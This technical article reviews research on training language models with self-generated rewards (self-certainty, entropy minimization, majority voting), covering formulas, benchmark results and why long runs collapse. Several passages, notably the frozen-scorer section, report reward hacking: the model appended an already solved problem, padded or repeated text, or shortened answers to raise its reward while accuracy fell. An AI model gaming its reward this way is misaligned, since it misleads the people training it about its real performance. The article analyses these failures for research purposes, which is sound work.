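Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Write $p_t(j)$ for the probability of token $j$ at step $t$, $V$ for the size of the vocabulary and $T$ for the length of the response. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one step:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_t(j)\log p_t(j)$$

It is 0 when one token has all the probability and $\log V$ when all tokens are equally likely. Trajectory entropy is the entropy of the distribution over whole responses. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ that the model actually wrote:

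$$-\log \pi(y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)$$

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The token entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) whichever token the model samples. The trajectory estimate adds 0.36 if the model samples the likely token and 2.30 if it samples any other. This also averages 0.94, but the trajectory estimate is noisier.

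Self-certainty compares the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution, in which every token has probability $1/V$:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{T\,V}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_t(j)\big)$$

Kang, Zhao and Song proposed it as a way to pick the best of several sampled answers. It is 0 for a uniform distribution and rises as the model becomes more confident. For a single step with four tokens, the two measures compare like this:

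| Next-token probabilities | Token entropy (nats) | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.02 | 3.80 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

Once the top token has a probability of 0.97, entropy can hardly fall further, but self-certainty has no upper limit. An increase from 0.97 to 0.997 lowers entropy by only 0.14 nats but raises self-certainty by 1.72, slightly more than the previous step did.

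In the last row, the model splits most of its probability between two tokens. Its entropy is much higher than at 0.97, which indicates less confidence, but its self-certainty is also higher, which indicates more. This happens because self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so the few plausible ones have little effect on the average, and the score depends mostly on how improbable the model makes all the others.

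These differences may matter less in training than the formulas suggest. *No Free Lunch* (2025) compares self-certainty, token entropy and trajectory entropy as rewards and shows mathematically that they are partly equivalent under certain conditions.

The reward's effect also depends on whether it is summed over the response or averaged per token. Each extra token lowers a sum of log-probabilities, so a sum favors short responses, while an average favors responses padded with predictable text. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) observed both effects in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for the summed log-probability of its response, response length and accuracy dropped sharply. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for the average, its responses became too long and training destabilized.

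### Training on self-certainty

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, replaces the correctness reward in GRPO with self-certainty. The model samples several responses to a problem, and training raises the probability of those in which it was more confident than usual.

Self-certainty almost never gives all the rollouts the same score, as a reward of 0 or 1 often can. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the overall scale of the differences doesn't affect the advantages. Three rollouts with scores of 10.00, 10.01 and 10.02 get advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, as they would with scores of 5, 10 and 15. A confidence reward therefore doesn't stop producing updates the way a format reward does once every rollout earns it.

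In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained two base models for one pass through the 7,500 training problems of MATH, which took 58 updates with 7 rollouts per problem. They also ran the correctness reward with the same settings and, for the larger model, a majority-vote reward. They tested the trained models on mathematics, on writing programs that solve contest problems (LiveCodeBench), and on predicting what a short Python function will return (CRUXEval-O).

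| Model and reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 0.2% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness | 74.7% | 56.0% | 5.6% | 32.8% |
| Self-certainty | 71.1% | 53.0% | 9.9% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correctness | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority-vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

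The paper's abstract describes the mathematics results as matching GRPO. But on Qwen2.5-3B, the self-certainty reward produced only about three quarters of the correctness reward's gain on both mathematics tests. The majority-vote reward came closer to the correctness reward's gain.

The smaller model's huge gains are weak evidence of better reasoning. Before training, it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so almost anything that got it to answer would have raised its scores.

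Self-certainty also raised scores unusually fast. After only 10 updates (1,280 problems), Qwen2.5-3B scored 61.8% on MATH-500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, both slightly above its final scores. The correctness run had reached only 59.6% and 75.8% by then but kept improving. Scores in the format runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B similarly jumped early and then plateaued. When all of the gain comes this early, it is more likely to reflect a change in how the model answers than new knowledge.

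Some training settings affect accuracy at least as much as the choice between self-certainty and correctness rewards. With 14 rollouts per problem instead of 7, self-certainty raised Qwen2.5-3B to 64.4% on MATH-500, higher than the correctness reward had reached with 7. Both rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 63.6% to 75.0%, and self-certainty finished 1.2 points ahead on Qwen2.5-14B.

Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with coin-flip rewards, and its performance fell severely, so the gains from self-certainty on this model don't come from the update procedure alone. They did not test a format reward, which would have been the harder baseline to beat.

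Self-certainty rewards improved two models outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 4.0 points on MATH-500 with self-certainty and 5.8 with correctness, while OLMo2-7B-SFT gained 7.0 and 7.2 points, respectively. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, OLMo2 models stayed flat or lost accuracy with format, random and incorrect-label rewards, so confidence seems to contain information that those rewards lack. OLMo's training data is public, which makes it easier to check for leaked test problems.

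OLMo2's harmful tendency to write Python may also explain its result. If the model is less confident when it writes code, rewarding self-certainty would have discouraged the code, as withholding rewards for Python did in Shao and colleagues' tests. Comparing the share of responses with code before and after training would show whether the tendency weakened.

The method needs a model that can already do the task to some extent. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which had not learned the chat format, kept scoring near zero. Zhao and colleagues also found that self-certainty was sensitive to training settings. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then got worse, while a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ worked.

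### The gains on code

Although Qwen2.5-3B was trained only on mathematics, the self-certainty reward raised its LiveCodeBench score by 6.0 points, while the correctness reward lowered it by 0.8. On CRUXEval-O, self-certainty raised the score by 18.0 points and the correctness reward raised it by 10.5. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to self-certainty scoring every token of a response, not just the final answer. They argue that the model learns to write out its reasoning before the code because doing so makes it more confident in what follows.

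The sample responses suggest that some of the difference on LiveCodeBench may also come from how often the models attempted the problem at all. In one problem, the prompt contained a template with a placeholder comment where the program should go. The untrained model returned the template unfilled, and it still did so after 10 and 20 updates of self-certainty training. After 30 updates it wrote a wrong program, and after 40 it wrote a correct one. In another example, the model trained on correctness returned the template unfilled.

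Scores on larger models fit this explanation. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored only 2.6% on LiveCodeBench, well below the 3B model, so that score can't reflect how well the 7B model programs. After training on mathematics, it reached 20.0% with the correctness reward and 19.0% with self-certainty. On Qwen2.5-14B, the scores with the two rewards were within half a point of each other. Self-certainty's advantage on LiveCodeBench thus appeared only on the two smallest Qwen models and, by less than a point, on Llama.

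It also depended on the strength of the KL penalty:

| KL penalty | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.8% | 8.1% |
| 0.0001 | 61.6% | 9.0% |
| 0.005 | 61.2% | 15.3% |
| 0.01 | 61.8% | 13.0% |

Without the penalty, or with a very small one, Qwen2.5-3B did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench than before training. The main comparison used 0.005, the best of these values for self-certainty on code. Zhao and colleagues used the same value for the correctness run without tuning it separately, so a different value might have improved that run too.

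CRUXEval-O is better evidence that self-certainty helps with code. On that benchmark, self-certainty beat the correctness reward by 7.5 points on the 3B model, 3.6 on the 7B model and 4.0 on the 14B model, but trailed it by 3.2 points on the 1.5B model.

### Scoring with a frozen model

In Intuitor, the model that writes the responses also scores them, so the scorer changes with every update. Zhao and colleagues also tested a fixed scorer, the untrained model. Around update 100, the model in training began adding a second, already solved problem after its answer, which raised its reward. Its responses suddenly became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. With the current model as the scorer, training remained stable.

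Adding an easy worked solution to a response can raise its self-certainty because self-certainty is an average over tokens. For example, if the working on a hard problem scores 15 and an equally long easy solution scores 20, adding the easy solution raises the average to 17.5 without improving the answer.

With majority voting, fixed labels were more stable. A fixed label leaves the model only one way to earn the reward, and the reward cannot exceed 1. A frozen confidence score gives the model much more to exploit because it covers the whole text and has no maximum.

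Scoring with the current model doesn't always prevent this kind of exploitation, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that it does. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. Under the original settings, with the current model as the scorer, this tendency grew and training collapsed. Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more responses. The prompt for the 3B model included an instruction to stop immediately after the boxed answer. Intuitor's stability therefore seems to come partly from prompts that discourage extra text.

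Using self-certainty as a reward rather than a loss also matters. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the weights to increase self-certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

### Entropy as the only objective

Entropy gives the same kind of signal, and other researchers have used it both as a loss and as a reward. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tried both on the same problems:

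- EM-FT works like ordinary fine-tuning. The model writes one response per problem, and training adjusts its weights directly to lower the token entropies $H_t$ along that response.
- EM-RL is reinforcement learning with 4 responses per problem. In one version the reward is $-\sum_t H_t$, the negative sum of the token entropies. In the other it is $\log \pi(y)$, the log-probability of the response.

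EM-RL uses the baseline from RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses from each response's reward. If four responses have summed entropies of 100, 120, 140 and 160, their rewards are −100, −120, −140 and −160. The last three rewards average −140, so the most confident response gets an advantage of −100 − (−140) = +40.

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics problems and a second model, Eurus-2-7B-SFT, on 25,000 programming problems. For comparison, they ran RLOO and GRPO with correctness rewards on the same problems. The mathematics average covers five tests and the coding average covers two.

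| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Mathematics average | LiveCodeBench | Coding average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 15.6% | 24.9% | 18.4% | 22.3% |
| RLOO, correctness | 73.0% | 23.3% | 43.9% | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| GRPO, correctness | 71.8% | 21.1% | 42.1% | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| Answer frequency | 73.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | – | – |
| EM-FT | 67.2% | 14.4% | 40.2% | 17.2% | 22.8% |
| EM-RL, log-probability | 67.2% | 21.1% | 41.6% | 21.7% | 26.4% |
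| EM-RL, token entropy | 70.8% | 18.9% | 42.9% | 24.5% | 27.0% |

EM-RL with token entropy gained 18.0 points on mathematics, compared with 19.0 for RLOO and 17.2 for GRPO. EM-FT did nearly as well with a single response per problem and about a thirteenth of the compute. The answer-frequency reward, a version of majority voting, can't be used on the coding problems, which is the main practical reason to use entropy instead.

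The correctness reward had a larger lead on harder or newer problems. On AIME, token-entropy training gained 3.3 points and RLOO gained 7.7, though the difference is little more than one problem. EM-FT gained nothing on LiveCodeBench. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's regularly updated problems differ too much from the model's pretraining data.

The correctness runs in the near-tie on mathematics were also rather weak. With the same base model, Shao and colleagues reached 78.5% on MATH-500 using the correctness reward, and the Baichuan team reached 72.8% using a format reward alone, higher than any of the three entropy runs here. Prompts and settings differ between these experiments, but entropy training has not been shown to beat a format reward on this model.

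The method also makes some use of correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues stopped all their reinforcement learning runs early, based on performance on a validation set. Early stopping matters for entropy training because the model's accuracy can fall if training goes on too long.

The near-tie disappeared on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. RLOO with the correctness reward raised the model's average over the five mathematics tests by 6.1 points, while each of the three entropy methods raised it by less than 1 point. On MATH-500, RLOO gained 11.4 points and the best entropy run gained 1.6. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacks some of the reasoning habits that Qwen models have from the start, which makes its confidence a poor guide to correctness.

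They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task in which the model reads statements about a person's values and predicts whether that person would agree with a new one. Its accuracy was 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% after. The model probably has general assumptions about what people value, and becoming more confident in them doesn't help it understand one particular person.

Because of these results, Agarwal and colleagues present entropy minimization mainly as a baseline. They ask researchers who propose new training methods to compare against it, to separate the method's contribution from what the base model could already do. The baseline is hard to beat on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where entropy minimization alone produces most of the usual gain. Llama gains much less from it, so a good result there is more informative about the new method's correctness signal.

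### RENT and its starting scores

RENT, the method in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, also rewards low token entropy. Like TTRL, it trains on the test problems themselves without their answers, except in the case of GSM8K. The paper compares RENT with TTRL, Intuitor, random rewards and a format reward, and RENT generally beats the format reward. The comparison with the format reward makes the paper more informative than Intuitor's experiments about whether rewarding confidence adds anything to rewarding format.

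The size of RENT's gains is harder to judge. The paper's text describes Qwen2.5-Math as starting near zero, but its main results table gives high starting scores. The difference matters a great deal, because the untrained model's score depends so heavily on the template, and much of a gain measured from near zero may come only from more readable answers. The lead over the format reward is a safer guide, since both runs should benefit from that kind of improvement. (Corrected starting scores shrink the gains in several other papers too.)

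### Lowering entropy without training

Agarwal and colleagues' third method, EM-INF, leaves the model's weights alone. It changes the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, each time the model is about to choose a token:

1. The model computes the logits for the next token as usual.
2. A program takes 5 to 15 small steps that change the logits so as to lower the entropy.
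3. It stops once the entropy reaches a minimum, usually between 0.1 and 0.5.
4. The model samples a token from the new probabilities, and the process starts afresh for the next one.

In symbols, the program minimizes

$$\max\big(H(\mathrm{softmax}(z)),\ \delta\big)$$

where $z$ is the list of logits, softmax is the function that turns them into probabilities, and $\delta$ is the minimum entropy. Each step adds $\eta\, p_i(\log p_i + H)$ to the logit of token $i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, a step with $\eta = 1$ adds 0.41 to the top token's logit and subtracts 0.14 from each of the others. The probabilities become 0.80 and three times 0.066, and the entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.72.

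EM-INF never changes which token is most likely, so it would have no effect under greedy decoding. It resembles lowering the temperature, which makes sampling less random. Unlike a lower temperature, it can reorder the less likely tokens when the model is very uncertain.

EM-INF changes no weights, so any gain from it must come from abilities the model already has. The table gives average scores over the five mathematics tests. Adaptive temperature, a simpler method, lowers the temperature at each token until the entropy reaches a target.

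| Model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Adaptive temperature | EM-INF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 44.2% | 45.1% | 45.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.8% | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.6% | 19.6% | 23.1% | 21.7% |

EM-INF added 1.5 to 2.2 points, and adaptive temperature did better on two of the three models. These gains show that a model can score higher without learning anything, but they are far smaller than the 18.0 points from EM-RL. The two results are hard to compare because EM-RL started from a base model that gave many unreadable or unfinished answers, while EM-INF used instruction-tuned models that gave fewer. EM-INF therefore does not show that all of EM-RL's gain was available without training.

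Training Llama for low entropy raised its average by less than a point, but lowering entropy at each token raised it by 2.1 points, and adaptive temperature raised it by 3.5. Llama's confidence must therefore be of some use, even if training on it brought little gain.

The paper's most striking claim for EM-INF is about SciCode, a test of scientific programming. When prompts included background information, EM-INF raised the share of main problems that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved from 4.6% to 10.7%, above the 9.2% solved by GPT-4o, then a leading model. But the test has only 65 main problems, so Qwen went from solving three to solving seven, while GPT-4o solved six. GPT-4o also solved more of the subproblems, 35.4% to Qwen's 27.1%.

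### One problem and ten steps

If entropy minimization only brings out existing abilities, it should need very little data. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem for ten steps. As in EM-FT, they directly lowered the average token entropy of the model's own responses.

In their example of a suitable problem, the wind pressure on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. At 8 miles per hour the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, and the model has to find the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The dataset's answer is 12.8 instead of 12.7, the cube root of 2,048, but the error doesn't affect training because training never uses the answer.

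| Test | Before | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 53.0% | 78.8% |
| Minerva Math | 11.0% | 35.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 17.2% | 39.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 44.1% | 70.3% |
| Logic puzzles | 1.0% | 17.4% |
| MBPP (basic Python) | 48.9% | 65.1% |

The model gained 21.9 points on average. A problem about sails can't have taught it to solve logic puzzles or write Python, so training must have elicited abilities that its starting scores didn't show.

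However, the headline scores that Gao and colleagues report are peak results. They trained 13,440 models, and the average over the four mathematics tests could differ by a factor of two between runs that differed only in random seed. They preferred a sampling temperature of 0.5 partly because its results varied more, which allowed higher peaks. A researcher without correct answers to check against would not know which run to keep.

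Gao and colleagues also used reference answers to choose the training problem. They sampled several responses to each candidate problem and looked for the one on which correctness varied most. If a share $s$ of the responses is right, the variance is $s(1-s)$, which is highest when half are right. The training itself is unsupervised, but someone with only unlabeled problems could not repeat this selection. The reference answer to the sail problem, 12.8, is wrong, so for that problem the selection measured how often the model answered 12.8.

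On the four mathematics tests, the average is 56.0%, close to the 55.1% of Wang and colleagues' model, which was trained on a single problem with the correctness reward. Most of the larger lead over all six tests comes from logic puzzles and code.

Other models gained much less:

| Model | Average before | After ten steps on one problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 42.9% |
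| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 49.3% | 44.5% |

Entropy minimization made SimpleRL-Zoo worse after it had already been trained by reinforcement learning with correctness rewards. The order of the two methods generally seems to matter. Gao and colleagues found that a model improved when correctness training came after entropy minimization and got worse when it came before. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar with self-certainty. Qwen2.5-3B reached 67.2% on MATH-500 after one pass with self-certainty and one with correctness, compared with 64.4% after two passes with correctness. Confidence training may be most useful as a short first stage that makes a model answer coherently before training with correctness rewards.

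Gao and colleagues describe entropy minimization as shaping the model's distribution rather than as learning. Their main evidence is that accuracy peaked around step 10 and then declined while the entropy loss kept falling. They also found that models trained this way do worse when sampling is more random, while models trained with correctness rewards often do better. This difference fits with sharpening, because a sharpened model depends on its top choices. It also agrees with the theorem that majority voting only strengthens answers the model already prefers.

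Qwen2.5-Math-7B might have seen the test problems in pretraining, so sharpening could be bringing out memorized answers. To rule this out, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, a version of the work for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a 7-billion-parameter model that the team pretrained from scratch on strictly decontaminated data. Training on one unlabeled problem for about ten steps again produced substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding.

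This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on leaked test problems, and it is stronger than a test on another public model would be, because the team controlled all of the model's training data. But the model could still have gained by finishing more of its responses or by putting its answers where the grader could extract them, and decontaminating the pretraining data does not rule that out.

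## What happens when training on self-generated rewards continues

Gao and colleagues used low entropy as the training signal for ten steps, and Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty for 58 steps. In longer runs, accuracy usually falls while the reward stays high or rises, a pattern researchers call collapse. How a self-generated reward compares with the correctness reward therefore depends heavily on when training stops.

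### Majority voting in long runs

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, once with the correctness reward and once with the majority-vote reward. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Early in training, the majority-vote run matched the correctness run or did slightly better. Its accuracy then declined, although the model's answers to the same problem agreed more and more often. Reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match the correctness reward, fell too, because when every rollout gives the same wrong answer, the majority vote rewards all of them.

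He and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by tuning the training settings. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 steps with 16, but it remained stable for a full pass through the data with 8 or fewer. More rollouts make the vote more reliable, so noise in the vote can't be the main cause of collapse. Updating the weights after every problem, instead of once per batch of 64, caused collapse within 20 steps. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

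Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the training data. He et al. see this as a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. That seems plausible for this reward, but they tuned the settings on only one model.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* found a similar pattern in the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the model trained on MATH or on old AIME problems, majority-vote rewards essentially matched the best held-out scores from correctness rewards. On the harder DAPO problems, the majority-vote run peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got worse, while the correctness run kept improving. At 16 problems per step, the model had seen only about half of the DAPO set when it peaked. Majority-vote training also collapsed on MATH, but only after more than two passes through the problems.

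The collapsed model answered almost every question with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. Its vote reward and its distance from the original model both jumped as accuracy fell. Someone without the correct answers could notice such a jump and go back to an earlier checkpoint, but a slow decline in accuracy would be much harder to spot.

Performance with majority voting also declined sharply in *Co-rewarding*'s experiments with three other Qwen models on MATH. Voting across each question and a rephrased version of it was more stable.

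### How different rewards fail

He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with settings tuned separately for each:

| Reward | Failure | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline | It scores only the final answer, so padding the working earns nothing |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline | It pushes less directly toward the most probable tokens |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short answers | Every extra token lowers the probability |
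| Average token entropy | Repetition | Predictable text lowers the average |
| Average log-probability | Repetition | Predictable text raises the average |

The preference for short answers is extreme. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token response has a probability of 0.36 and a 200-token response has a probability of 0.00004.

Self-certainty looks fairly safe in this comparison, partly because it changed the model so little. It neither caused collapse nor improved accuracy much across different numbers of rollouts. It did worse in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), where three models trained on self-certainty improved at first. Accuracy on MATH then fell to zero for two of them, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while self-certainty continued to rise.

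### Early format gains and later losses

*No Free Lunch* trained several models on MATH with self-certainty and two entropy rewards. The base models Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B generally improved for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below their starting accuracy. The paper also counts how many MATH-500 problems Qwen2.5-3B got right with and without the required format:

| Step | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | All right answers |
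|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but in its own breakdown that is the number of wrong answers.)

After 20 steps, the model's score had risen by 28 problems under strict grading but fallen by 2 under lenient grading, so the early improvement in this run came entirely from format. By step 40, the strict score was back where it started, and the model was solving 30 fewer problems.

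Zhao and colleagues trained the same model with nearly the same settings, and its performance hardly declined over 58 updates, perhaps because they prompted it to stop after the boxed answer.

*No Free Lunch* attributes the decline to the loss of words such as "but" and "wait", which models use when they reconsider their reasoning. These words became less than half as common in Qwen2.5-3B's responses within 40 training steps. Using fewer of them may at first help a model finish its response, but may later lead it to settle on an answer too soon. In Qwen3-4B, however, their frequency barely fell after step 20, so this explanation may not cover every model.

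Instruction-tuned models gained little from any of these rewards. To test whether low initial entropy was the reason, the team mixed the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Mixtures with up to 15% instruction-tuned weights improved clearly, but a mixture with 20% barely did. The 15% and 20% mixtures differed only slightly in entropy, at 0.489 and 0.436. A better explanation may be that the 20% mixture already followed the format, so it had less to gain.

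In He and colleagues' tests, base models collapsed sooner than fine-tuned ones, even though they started with higher entropy. Reward accuracy fell to near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed above 80% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had been fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A base model may therefore do worse than a fine-tuned one in a long run, even if it gains more from a short one.

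### Three rewards on 1,024 problems

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared correctness, self-certainty and majority vote as rewards on training sets of 1,024 problems. They used Qwen and Llama models and covered mathematics, science and graph puzzles.

Self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting. Majority-voting rewards helped only models specialized in mathematics, such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which improved on both mathematics and science. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, but after 500 steps its answers converged and its accuracy collapsed.

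The choice of problems made this a hard test for majority voting. For each model, Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, which removed the problems it always got right, where the vote is safest. But ordinary training sets also contain many problems that a model solves only some of the time, so the result is still a serious warning about replacing the correctness reward.

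Additional training beforehand can make majority voting work as a reward. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with explicit reasoning. Training with majority voting then improved its scores, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version stayed flat or got worse. Majority voting didn't work when the fine-tuning used only final solutions to the same problems, even after the extra mathematical text.

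They argue that the model learned from the explicit reasoning to write steps that support its answers. However, they had kept only reasoning that led to a right answer, so a correctness signal had already shaped the model before majority voting began.

### Why small training sets are safer

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on subsets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

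Repetition can't be the cause of the collapse, since the model saw each of the 32 problems 600 times but each of the 16,384 barely more than once. To test their idea that a small set changes the model only locally, He and colleagues measured the trained model's KL divergence from the original. It was only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems. Training on 512 problems made it about twice as large, which seems a small difference to explain why one run is stable and the other collapses.

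Training on a small set can also leave no differences in reward to learn from. When *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model's rollouts soon agreed on one answer for nearly every problem. They then all earned the same reward, so the updates stopped while accuracy was still high. This helps explain TTRL's success, since Zuo and colleagues trained on small test sets. One of these sets, MATH-500, is close to the size at which Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed, but its problems are easier than DAPO's.

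### A shared direction in the weights

The theory that majority voting sharpens each problem's own majority answer doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to every problem, or why more problems would make this likelier. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes both effects to the weights that the problems share. Some changes to the weights affect mainly one problem, while others shift all answers the same way, for example toward a particular number or toward short answers. Changes that shift all answers are rewarded on every problem at once.

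Ding's simplest model has $N$ problems with two possible answers each, + and −. The model answers + to problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, whose log-odds are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, $v$ affects all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect. With three rollouts per problem, majority voting pushes the log-odds by an average of

$$F(z_i) = p_i(1-p_i)(2p_i-1)$$

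which favors whichever answer is already more likely. The log-odds then change at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{F(z_i)}{N} + \lambda^2 \langle F \rangle$$

where $\langle F \rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The effect of a problem's own parameter shrinks as $N$ grows, because the problem comes up less often. The shared effect doesn't shrink, because every problem contributes to it.

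Suppose the model answers + 62% of the time on half the problems and 38% of the time on the others. The pushes are +0.058 and −0.058, so they cancel. If chance shifts these probabilities to 65% and 40%, the pushes become +0.067 and −0.047. Their average is about +0.01, which makes the model even more likely to answer + on all the problems.

Training reverses the same shift in a more confident model. If the model starts at 88% and 12%, the shift takes it to 89% and 13%, and the pushes become +0.076 and −0.084, which move the answers back. With three rollouts, the boundary between the two cases is at 79% and 21%.

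Collapse therefore depends on a race. Training on each problem makes the model more confident, which eventually protects it, but with more problems this takes longer and a shared shift has more time to grow. The critical number of problems is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\big(F^*/F(a)\big)}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance shift, $a$ is the size of the log-odds at the start, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the push at the boundary. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$, the critical number was 536 when the model started at 62% and 8,740 when it started at 75%.

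This dependence on confidence may explain why, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for three passes on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, without collapsing. Its accuracy was comparable to that of training on the whole set with correctness rewards. Choosing the problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed worked, so selecting them didn't require the correct answers.

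### Removing the shared direction

Ding tested the explanation on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network reads six digits and predicts whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained it briefly with correct answers, then with majority voting alone.

To remove the shared direction, Ding ran the network on each input and on a copy with the two halves swapped, and used the difference between the outputs. Any change that raises the output equally for all inputs then cancels. Ding also put a shared bias back in different strengths:

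| Network | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 190 of 252 |
| Shared direction removed | 0 of 168 |
| Weak shared bias restored | 132 of 168 |
| Strong shared bias restored | 335 of 336 |

The runs with the restored bias are the better evidence. Swapping the halves always reverses the right answer, so taking the difference also builds this fact into the network, which might have helped on its own. Restoring the bias caused collapse even with this advantage.

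The experiment shows that a shared direction can cause collapse, but Ding did not test any pretrained language models, so it does not show that this happens in them. Even for the small network, forecasts from its initial state were right in 71% of cases, slightly below the 73% that would have come from always forecasting collapse.

Stopping the network from always giving the same answer didn't preserve accuracy either. Ding added a reward for keeping the two answers balanced, and when this reward was strong enough, none of 24 runs collapsed to one answer. But accuracy fell to about chance, because the network learned another arbitrary rule that kept its answers balanced.

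### Time to collapse as a predictor

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes it as unsettled when training without labels works, so a test of a particular model that takes little compute would be useful. He et al. propose training the model with majority voting and counting the steps until reward accuracy falls below 1%. Among the seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models they tested, those that took more steps to reach this point also gained more on AIME 2024 from training with the correctness reward. The step count predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did.

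This makes sense because both kinds of training work better when a model's preferred answers are often right. The test can also be fast. With an update after every problem, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. He and colleagues estimate that the test took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion to train all seven models on correctness.

However, three of the seven models collapsed almost at once and the other four lasted over 100 steps, so the test may separate weak candidates from strong ones without ranking the strong ones reliably. He et al. also say the test needs no correct answers, but their definition of reward accuracy requires them. Without labels, the test would need a substitute measure, such as the step at which nearly all of a model's rollouts agree.

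### Peak scores and early stopping

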